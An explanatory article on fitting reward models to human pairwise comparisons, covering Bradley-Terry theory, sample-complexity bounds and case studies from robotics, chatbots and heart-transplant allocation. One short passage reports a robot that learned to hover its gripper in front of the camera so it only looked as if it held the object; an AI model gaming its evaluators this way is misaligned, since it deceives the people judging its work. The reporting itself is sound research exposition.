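# Learning reward models from human preference comparisons, and how many comparisons it takes

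## What a reward model is and how comparisons train it

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that scores what an AI system might produce or do. Developers use one when they want behaviour that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful reply from a chatbot or a robot movement that people find acceptable. People compare pairs of examples and pick the better one in each. A learning algorithm then searches for a scoring function that agrees with their picks, and its scores replace human judgements during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the second of three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The same kind of fitting is used in kidney exchanges and recommendation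 systems, as Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, and the statistics behind it are almost a century old.

### Utility, features and margin

The method assumes that a person values every option to some degree, and that a function u, called the *utility function*, gives that degree as a number. Nobody observes the utility function directly, and the reward model approximates it. Much of the literature calls both of them "the reward", which makes it easy to forget that the reward model is an estimate of the utility function.

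An algorithm needs options in numerical form, so each option is described by a list of m numbers, called its *features*. In the simplest case, utility is a weighted sum of the features, so learning the utility function means learning the m weights. Ge and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so utility also lies between 0 and 1. For a language model, the features have no names. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that they are usually the output of the network with its last layer removed, which can mean thousands of numbers for each reply.

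Suppose a person values two features of a chatbot's replies, accuracy and brevity, with true weights 0.7 and 0.3. Reply a scores 0.6 on accuracy and 0.8 on brevity, and reply b scores 0.8 and 0.7, so their utilities are 0.66 and 0.77. The feature difference, b minus a, is (0.2, −0.1). The utility difference, called the *margin* of the pair, is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11. A *comparison* consists of one such pair and the person's choice of a or b.

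### From a margin to an answer

If people always chose the option with the higher utility, the answer here would be b every time. Real judges are less consistent than that, and the classical models take the inconsistency as their starting point. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities with no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, and supposed that a judge's impression of each specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The judge reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. If all impressions fluctuate independently and with the same standard deviation s, then

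P(b preferred to a) = Φ((u(b) − u(a)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The version that dominates machine learning puts a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(b preferred to a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(b) − u(a)))).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this *Bradley-Terry model* in 1952 for taste tests, including one on roast pork that Bradley (1982) revisited in *Paired Comparisons*. They had independently rediscovered a method that Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in the 1920s, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. This model, too, can be interpreted in terms of fluctuating impressions. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the logistic formula follows if the noise on each option has a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to a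 bell curve but lopsided. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two formulas usually produce very similar fitted models, so the choice between them seldom matters much in practice. The logistic formula is easier to handle because the logarithm of the odds of b over a equals the margin.

Both are examples of an *answer model*, a rule F that turns a margin into the probability of each answer. F must give probability one half at a margin of zero, and the two probabilities for a pair must add up to 1. The noise-free judge is the limiting case in which F jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. People may not answer by any of these rules.

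In the example, the margin of 0.11 gives reply b a Bradley-Terry probability of about 0.527, so one answer carries almost no information. An experimenter would need about 900 independent answers on this pair to be 95 per cent sure that the majority favours the better reply. If all utilities are multiplied by ten and the noise stays the same, the margin becomes 1.1, the probability rises to about 0.75, and nine answers suffice, even though the ranking of the replies has not changed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify the margin as one of two factors that govern how many comparisons a Bradley-Terry fit needs. The other is how well the comparisons connect the options with one another.

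The convention that weights add up to 1 caps every margin at 1, and under the standard logistic curve a margin of 1 produces only 73 per cent agreement. Anyone who combines this convention with that curve therefore assumes a rather noisy judge before collecting any data.

### Fitting the reward model

Write r for the reward model. The usual way to fit it is *maximum likelihood*: choose the r under which the answers that people actually gave would have been most probable. With Bradley-Terry answers this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of the *pairwise logistic loss*

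log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that r assigns to the observed answer. The loss is 0.693 when r gives the two options equal scores, 0.105 when it puts the observed answer at 90 per cent, and 2.303 when it puts that answer at 10 per cent. Confident errors cost far more than hesitation.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each training step takes the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, multiplies them by the probability the current model gave to the opposite answer, and moves the weights a little in that direction. If the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), reply b scores 0.05 higher than reply a, and the model gives a probability of about 0.488 to the person picking a. If the person picks b, the step points along (0.098, −0.049), which raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on brevity.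 But 47 times in 100 the person will pick a, and the step will point the other way. Averaged over both answers, the step is only (0.003, −0.0015), about a thirtieth of the step from picking b. The fit depends on this small average, which emerges only when the noise in many comparisons cancels out.

More answers on this one pair would only fix the margin at 0.11. If the weights need not add up to 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.1 produce the same margin as 0.7 and 0.3. To tell these two sets of weights apart, the learner needs pairs that differ in other ways.

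Large reward models use the same loss with a more complex r. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, engineers add a small linear layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and reply together. They run the model on the chosen and the rejected reply, feed the difference between the two scores into the loss, and usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. Theoretical work tends to simplify this design. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features stay fixed and that training adjusts only the final layer, although they acknowledge that the features can also change during reward learning in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with this method.

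### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends on r only through the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no predicted probability, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two scoring functions. For a chatbot, people compare replies to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ for every prompt, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to that prompt.

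Researchers choose the zero point for scores by convention. Thurstone set one specimen's score to zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, shifted the reward model's scores so that demonstrations written by human labellers averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began.

Whether comparisons determine the reward's scale depends on what is known about the noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that if the width of the noise is fixed, as in the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the reward up to an added constant. If the width is unknown, they leave the scale undetermined as well, because doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The tenfold change in the example could therefore describe a person who cares ten times as much or one who judges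 ten times as steadily, since both would give identical answers.

Noise in a judge's answers makes it possible to measure strength of preference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contrasts noisy comparisons, which carry cardinal information (how much better), with noise-free ones, which carry only ordinal information (which is better). When a judge compares a and b 1,000 times and picks b 527 times, we can estimate how much better b is, provided that the assumed answer model is right. If the judge picked b every time, we would know only that b is better.

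The reward model's scores are usually used to train a *policy*, which gives the probability of each output for a given input. The system generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Zeng and colleagues write the objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the original one. The exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

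Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, but policy training doesn't need it, because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels in that rescaling. The scale does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### What counts as learning from few comparisons

How many comparisons are enough depends on the standard of success. Ge and colleagues adapt the *probably approximately correct* standard from learning theory. It requires a measure of error, such as the share of new pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly, along with a tolerated error ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ. A class of utility functions is *learnable* if there is an algorithm and a number n(ε, δ) such that, whatever distribution the pairs come from, n(ε, δ) or more comparisons yield a reward model with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The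 smallest such number is the *sample complexity*.

The guarantee allows an error rate of ε because finite data rarely determine a utility function exactly, and a failure probability of δ because any batch of comparisons may be unrepresentative by bad luck. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee means that if someone collected data and fitted a model 100 times, about 99 or more of the models would misrank at most 5% of new pairs.

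A class is *efficiently learnable* if the required number of comparisons grows no faster than some polynomial in m, 1/ε and 1/δ. This rules out exponential growth. With 50 features, m² is 2,500 comparisons, while 2 to the power m is about a million billion. A polynomial requirement can still be impractical. For example, m¹⁰ meets the definition, but with 50 features it is far more comparisons than anyone could collect. The definition also counts only comparisons, so an algorithm that needs few of them but takes an impractical amount of computing time would qualify.

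The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold "whatever distribution the pairs come from", so a single unhelpful distribution is enough to break it. Much therefore depends on who chooses the pairs. In *passive learning*, the pairs come from a distribution outside the learner's control, such as a log of replies that users happened to see side by side. In *active learning*, the learner picks each pair, usually after seeing the earlier answers.

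In the accuracy and brevity example, where the weights add up to 1, suppose earlier answers have placed the accuracy weight between 0.6 and 1. An active learner can construct a pair with feature difference (0.2, −0.8), whose margin equals the accuracy weight minus 0.8. A noise-free answer then reveals which half of the interval contains the weight, and the next pair can halve it again. A passive learner has to wait for such a pair to turn up. Noise makes this method somewhat less effective, because a pair this informative almost always has a small margin. If the true weight is 0.7, the margin is −0.1, and a Bradley-Terry judge would give the right answer only about 52 times in 100. Reward modelling for language models falls between the two settings, though Ge and colleagues consider it closer to the active one, since developers carefully select the pairs before asking anyone to judge them.

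In 2024, Ge and colleagues described the question of when a utility function can be learned from few comparisons as largely open, even for linear utilities, where only m weights are unknown. The exception they named was a theorem by Zhu and colleagues, under which the error in the weights after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to the square root of (m + log(1/δ))/n if answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that theorem, the error is measured only along the directions in which the compared options differ, and both a linear utility and a particular answer model are assumed. Someone building or judging a reward model also needs to know for which other utility functions, answer models and choices of pairs a feasible number of comparisons is enough.

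## Deciding whether to ask for comparisons

Instead of collecting comparisons, a developer can write the reward as a formula, ask people for ratings, have them demonstrate the task, or let a program check the result. Comparisons look attractive when people can recognise a good result more reliably than they can define, score or produce one. This is often plausible, but researchers have tested it directly less often than the method's popularity would suggest.

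### Writing the reward by hand

A hand-written reward function needs no annotators, and anyone can inspect it, but the right one can be hard to find. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a bonus for height and two smaller terms, all with hand-picked coefficients. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. This was a single task, and the method's inventors judged the elegance themselves.

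Summarisation offers a more systematic test. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) checked ROUGE against human choices. On pairs of summaries from models that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57 per cent of the time. Summaries from the paper's better models, trained with human feedback, needed finer judgement to compare. On pairs of these, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, while the paper's reward models agreed with the labellers 62 per cent of the time.

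A reward model learned from human comparisons can reward behavior that only looks correct to the evaluators. OpenAI's evaluators watched videos of a robot learning to grasp objects, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A formula that used the object's position in the simulator would not have rewarded this. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

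### Asking for ratings

A clear advantage of ratings over comparisons is that a 6 out of 7 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas comparisons leave each prompt's zero point free. Whether it does mean the same thing depends on how consistently people use the scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because they found that people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores, especially for robot movement.

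They also ran a test without human raters. A program that knew the true reward supplied either exact scores or exact comparisons, and the learner fit a reward model to them. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. So part of the case for comparisons is that they can be easier to fit, which would be true even if people were perfect raters.

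The most direct evidence about people comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, partly by comparing two pieces and partly by scoring each piece against a rubric, a list of criteria that carry points. The researchers had prompted one language model to write at three levels of quality, which gave them an intended order to check the judgments against. The ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with that order, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time.

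Single judgements were much less accurate. A comparison favoured the intended better piece 66.9 per cent of the time and a rubric score 54.2 per cent. With about 50 comparisons per task, that modest edge over chance was enough to put three levels in order, but the rubric scores were so close to chance that combining them helped little. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only these rubrics and quality differences produced by prompting. It also doesn't show how well a plain overall rating would have done, since a rating doesn't break quality into parts as a rubric does.

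For years, the two formats were not compared fairly as training data for reward models, because each dataset contained only one of them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added comparisons to a set of replies that already had ratings and ran what they describe as the first head-to-head test on matched data. They then proposed a way to train on both formats. For Meta's earlier Llama 2 chat models, annotators had to choose one reply and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, which adds some of the information of a rating to a comparison.

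Rubrics are also attractive for training because they are easy to audit and a language model can apply them to any number of outputs. Yang and colleagues cite work in which policies trained on rubrics followed instructions better than those trained on preference-based reward models. Rubrics and comparisons can also be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question, rewarding it when the rubric ranks reports as people did. These rubrics predicted held-out human preferences better than general ones written by people. Adding format checks and a language model's quality grades to the reward gave the best accuracy, but human preferences alone did nearly as well. This method still requires collecting comparisons, because the model learns to write rubrics from them.

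### Asking for demonstrations

A demonstration contains more information than a comparison, because it shows a complete good answer, not just which of two answers is better. But someone has to be able to produce the demonstration. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. People can judge its movements by eye but would struggle to control it.

The limit is less obvious with text, since people can write. But Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers had compared 180 human-written examples with the model's outputs and found that the outputs were often as good. More writing of that standard would have added little, so Meta moved the annotation effort to comparisons. A person can still pick the better of two answers when both are at least as good as what that person would have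 written.

Two well-known results seem to show that comparisons beat demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained on demonstrations alone 73.4 per cent of the time. In the summarisation study, people preferred the summaries of a small model trained with human feedback to the original human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

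Neither study gave the two methods equal budgets. InstructGPT was the demonstration-trained model further trained on comparisons, so it had strictly more human input. Stiennon and colleagues say their comparisons cost so much that they could not afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Their imitating models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Differences in summary length also explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at their larger model size. These studies show that comparisons improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations, but they leave open how best to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons.

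In practice, developers use both demonstrations and comparisons, and demonstrations can also serve as comparisons. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that first trains the system to imitate human demonstrations, then trains the reward model to score each demonstration above anything the system does. This provides extra comparisons without asking people for more judgments, but the comparisons are correct only if the human performs better than the system.

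### Automatic checks and labels written by AI

There is little reason to ask people which of two results they prefer when a program can verify the result. A script can match the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code as many times as training requires. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note the success of such checks but argue that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. For example, no script can establish whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

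A cheaper substitute for people is to have a language model answer the comparison questions. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, prove a result that puts a rough price on such labels. Suppose a developer has N₀ correct labels and adds N labels from an AI, each wrong with probability ε. Compared with using the correct labels alone, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks by a factor of at least

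√(1 + N(1 − 2ε)²/N₀).

Each AI label thus counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one. At an error rate of 20 per cent that is 0.36, so roughly three AI labels are equivalent to one correct label. At 40 per cent it is 0.04, so it takes 25. The theorem assumes that errors are random and symmetric. An AI judge that consistently favours long answers would violate this assumption, and adding more of its labels would only reinforce the bias.

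Xu and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics and science problems. Their model solves each problem several times, and they treat a solution with the most common final answer as better than one with the least common. They send pairs that look doubtful to a trusted labeller. After four rounds, one of their two models solved 43.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 23.5, compared with 34.6 when the labeller received randomly chosen pairs instead. These problems have checkable answers, and agreement between attempts is a good clue to correctness, but it may not be a clue to good tone or tact.

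### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the tasks' own rewards. In most of the experiments, contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, both lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one or called them equal, which took three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks.

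Each Atari game took 5,500 answers, and the results were more uneven. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which guided the learner better than the game's score did. The human results come from single runs, so small differences between games mean little.

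All this took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing for a game, and concluded that there was little left to gain from needing fewer answers. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time in their study at about $48,500 for some 3,000 judgements, or roughly $16 each, which is about two thousand times as much per answer. The number of comparisons therefore matters much more when the judges are experts.

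People also had to keep comparing clips during training. When the team collected comparisons only at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained too little good play to show that scoring mattered too.

### Language models

The summarisation study used 64,832 comparisons, nearly a hundred times as many as a robot task. Labellers had to read a Reddit post and two summaries of it for each comparison, and the whole set took thousands of hours. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took almost two minutes, compared with a few seconds for robot clips.

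InstructGPT's developers reduced the reading by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers implies six comparisons, and a ranking of nine implies 36, so 33,000 training prompts give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, because if a beats b and b beats c, the ranking already implies that a beats c. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, not 36. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

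Meta chose pairwise comparisons for Llama 2 because they let it cover a wider range of prompts. Annotators wrote a prompt, received two replies from different versions of the model and picked the one they preferred, judging helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons this way. Public datasets brought the total to 2,919,326, including over a million comparisons from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Meta collected new batches every week because a reward model that wasn't trained on the latest chat model's replies could quickly become inaccurate on them.

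Meta's reward model for helpfulness was trained on more than a million comparisons, but it did little better than chance on close pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test, it picked the same reply as the annotator in 80.7 per cent of cases where the annotator had called that reply significantly better, but in only 54.7 per cent of cases where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Overall, it agreed with the annotator in 63.2 per cent of cases. Because the margin between the replies is small, close pairs give a reward model little information, but they still count towards the total number of comparisons.

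Published totals have since grown far beyond what people could label. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Humans took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of these pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled others after seeing similar examples that humans had verified. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs, looked for human-labelled pairs that it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs for the next round.

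The second stage used no human annotators. Pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction stayed in the dataset, and language models judged the rest again. The team used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, as a further filter. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs that remained averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model they tested, which was nearly nine times its size.

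Volume does not seem to explain most of that gain. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the team's starting model. In a smaller experiment on one round of the first stage, filtering pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Annotators raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, by 1.1 when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they used the full protocol and its tools. If the language models' errors were purely random, we would expect their filtering to help more, given the theorem by Xu and colleagues. The errors were more likely systematic, although Liu and colleagues also suspect that the models were weak judges.

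### Recommendation and personal taste

A company can pay contractors to answer thousands of questions, but a recommender system or personal assistant has to learn from users who came for something else. The heart transplant study described below gives some idea of how many questions such users will tolerate: participants who dropped out did so after 8.3 questions on average. Those questions were demanding, and someone choosing between two films might answer more.

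Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of remaining utility functions, so eight answers can distinguish at most 256. The transplant study has only six features, but at the accuracy its designers wanted, there were millions of candidate weightings. Singling out one of a million takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers, even if every question is perfectly chosen and every answer is correct. Users will usually lose patience before a system that learns each of them from scratch can identify their utility function.

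The obvious remedy is to pool comparisons from different users, which works to the extent that they want similar things. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, reports that reward models trained on four groups of labellers and tested on a fifth were 69.6 per cent accurate, compared with 72.4 per cent for labellers in the training groups. The labellers were all paid contractors working to the same instructions, which must have made them more alike than the users of a public service.

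Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, asked for no comparisons. They pooled logged chatbot conversations from ordinary users and searched for signs of satisfaction in what people typed after each reply. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent contained no explicit verdict on the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. After further filtering, the team had 186,000 replies labelled on a four-step scale. The resulting reward models did worse than most conventional ones on one standard test but better on another that penalises a preference for style over substance. For the same amount of data, drawing from ten times as many users consistently gave better models.

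Free feedback also brings errors that a questionnaire would avoid. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected just 572 such labels, which raised their smaller model's accuracy at recognising justified refusals from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. The same correction lowered its accuracy at recognising when an ordinary request deserved a helpful answer, from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. A pooled model of this kind also gives everyone the same scores, so it can predict what users tend to like but not how one user's taste differs from the rest. To learn that, a service still has to ask that user or watch what they do.

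### Allocating donor hearts

Earlier studies of how to allocate scarce organs tended to ask people which of two patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems. Participants saw two columns of six figures each, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. They chose the column they preferred or answered that it was too close to call.

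The study assumes a linear utility function with six weights, and an algorithm chose each question based on the earlier answers. The 26 people who finished, all recruited from academic communities, needed an average of 39.8 comparisons, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten test questions. The fitted utility functions predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent after leaving out those that were too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, language models given the explanations did no better than the six weights.

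The weights, averaged over participants, were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and only 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on these averages and simulated it on US transplant records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the existing US policy.

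The improvement over existing policy is large, but not much of it depended on the comparisons. A simple rule that always gives the heart to the patient with the most years to gain, without consulting anyone about weights, reached 92 per cent. The comparisons mainly added a better balance, with the trained policy raising the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients to 66.2 per cent, against 60.8 under the simple rule. All these percentages depend on the weights of 26 academics. Patients or surgeons might weigh the outcomes differently, which would change the policies' scores.

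### Why the counts differ so much

The cases range from about 40 comparisons to 26 million.

| Case | What people compared | Who answered | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart allocation, Zilberstein and colleagues | Two sets of six outcomes | 26 volunteers | 39.8 per person, about 1,035 in all | 80% of clear test answers predicted |
| Simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
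| Robot backflip, Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1–2 seconds | The researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Atari games, Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Mixed |
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of a post | Hired labellers | 64,832 | Preferred to human-written summaries |
| InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Rankings of 4–9 answers | About 40 contractors | 0.2–1.2 million implied pairs | Preferred to demonstrations alone 73.4% of the time |
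| Llama 2 chat models, *Llama 2* | Two replies to a prompt | Hired annotators | 1.4 million, plus 1.5 million public | 63.2% agreement on helpfulness |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues | Two replies to a prompt | People for a small part, then AI | 26 million kept of 40 million | Average of 85.8 on seven tests |

Part of the spread probably reflects how much each model had to learn. The heart study had six unknown weights. The robots' true rewards were simple functions of positions and speeds, while the Atari reward model had to work from images and needed about eight times as many answers. Zhu and colleagues' theorem on linear utilities implies that the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. At that rate, if six features take 40 comparisons, 4,000 features would take about 27,000, which is within a factor of three of the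 number in the summarisation study. This is only a rough guide, because the heart study chose its questions adaptively and the summarisation study did not fit a linear function of fixed features.

The breadth of the task also affects how many comparisons are needed. A robot task involves one behaviour, whereas a chatbot has to handle poems, legal questions and attempts to extract dangerous advice, and comparisons for one kind of request may be of little use for another. Chatbot developers also keep changing the policy, which changes the replies the reward model must score, so old comparisons become less useful.

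The table shows how many comparisons developers collected, not the fewest each task needed, and developers stop collecting for reasons of time and money as well as accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' early experiments, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of the 16 million then available, outperformed the best earlier open model. What counts as a comparison also varies widely, from a volunteer's considered choice between two futures for a transplant system to an AI-written label that no person read.

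## Deciding what the learned utility must get right

A reward model with the wrong weights can still pick the better option in nearly every new pair, and it can still lead to the best policy. Before working out how many comparisons are needed, a developer therefore has to decide which error matters: misranked pairs, wrong weights, wrong margins, or utility lost when a policy acts on the scores. On the same data, one of these errors may fall below 5 per cent after about a hundred comparisons while another never shrinks. Most known results assume that utility is a weighted sum of m known features.

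### Predicting which option is better

Prediction error is the share of new pairs, drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, that the reward model misranks. Ge and colleagues measure it against the person's true utility rather than the person's next answer, so a mistake in that answer doesn't count against the model.

When people answer without noise, predicting their comparisons is a classic problem in learning theory. Each pair is a point in m-dimensional space, given by the features of b minus the features of a. The person picks b exactly when the weighted sum of these differences is positive, so the true weights define a flat boundary through the origin, separating the b answers from the a answers. Each side of the boundary is called a *halfspace*, and learning to predict comparisons means learning a halfspace from labelled points.

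Suppose utility depends on two features, accuracy with weight p and brevity with weight 1 − p. For a pair of chatbot replies with feature difference (0.2, −0.1), the margin is 0.2p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. Every pair that involves a trade-off has a threshold like this, and from a noise-free answer the learner can tell which side of the threshold p is on. If the learner picks any value that fits all n answers, it misranks only the pairs whose thresholds lie between that value and the true p. If these make up more than a share ε of all pairs, then none of the n training thresholds fell in the interval next to p, on the same side as the learner's value, that contains a share ε of all thresholds. For a given side of p, this has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of misranking more than a share ε of pairs is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. About ln(2/δ)/ε comparisons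 are therefore enough to keep that probability to at most δ, which is 106 comparisons for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

For m features, Ge and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a sample complexity of order

(m + log(1/δ))/ε.

They credit this bound to a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. But the classical bound is slightly weaker, as Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets out. Vapnik and the 1989 paper established an upper bound of order

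(m log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

which holds for any algorithm whose output fits all the training answers. The extra factor is about 3 at an error of 5 per cent and about 7 at 0.1 per cent.

Hanneke removed the factor by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and letting them vote. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) also credits this result with closing the gap. The result doesn't fully resolve the problem for reward models, because a majority vote among utility functions need not be a utility function. For example, three sets of weights might rank three options as a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. The majority then prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and no scores can reproduce such a cycle.

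In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved that the support vector machine learns halfspaces at the faster rate, answering a question open since 1974. Among all sets of weights that fit every answer, this algorithm outputs the single set that keeps the training points as far as possible from the boundary. Theorem 1 is therefore correct, but it depends on the 2020 result. A learner that uses any weights that fit has only the older guarantee in general.

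These formulas show how the number of comparisons needed grows, but they are less useful for setting a budget. Hanneke quotes a lower bound of (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ), which implies that no algorithm can guarantee 5 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence on every distribution from fewer than 88 comparisons. That is close to the 106 that suffice for two features. With 50 features, the lower bound that grows with the number of features is only about 30, because its proof divides by 32, while Theorem 1's formula with a constant of 1 gives about 1,100. Noise also changes the number needed, because answers to pairs with tiny margins are then almost random.

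### Recovering the weights

Suppose no pair in the two-feature example has a threshold between 0.4 and 0.9. Then every accuracy weight in that range ranks every pair the same way. A learner that estimates the weight as 0.45 when it is really 0.85 never misranks a pair, but anyone who reads its weights as a description of the person's values will wrongly conclude that brevity matters more to them than accuracy.

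Ge and colleagues measure this kind of error by the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Their Theorem 8 shows that with noise-free answers there are distributions of pairs from which no algorithm can recover the weights, however many comparisons it receives. The proof is short:

1. Let b beat a on every feature in every pair. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the margin is always positive, so the person always picks b.
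2. The answers are then the same for all possible weights. The learner sees the same data whether the true weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its output cannot depend on which is true.
3. Those two sets of weights are √2 apart, so any guess is at least √2/2 away from one of them. Its squared error for that one is at least 1/2.
4. For at least one of the two, the learner therefore has a squared error of 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2, and no amount of data changes this.

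The theorem's wording covers every ε and δ below 1, but the proof only works for values below 1/2. With two features, always guessing (0.5, 0.5) keeps the squared error at or below 1/2 without any data. The correction is minor because nobody would accept an error that large.

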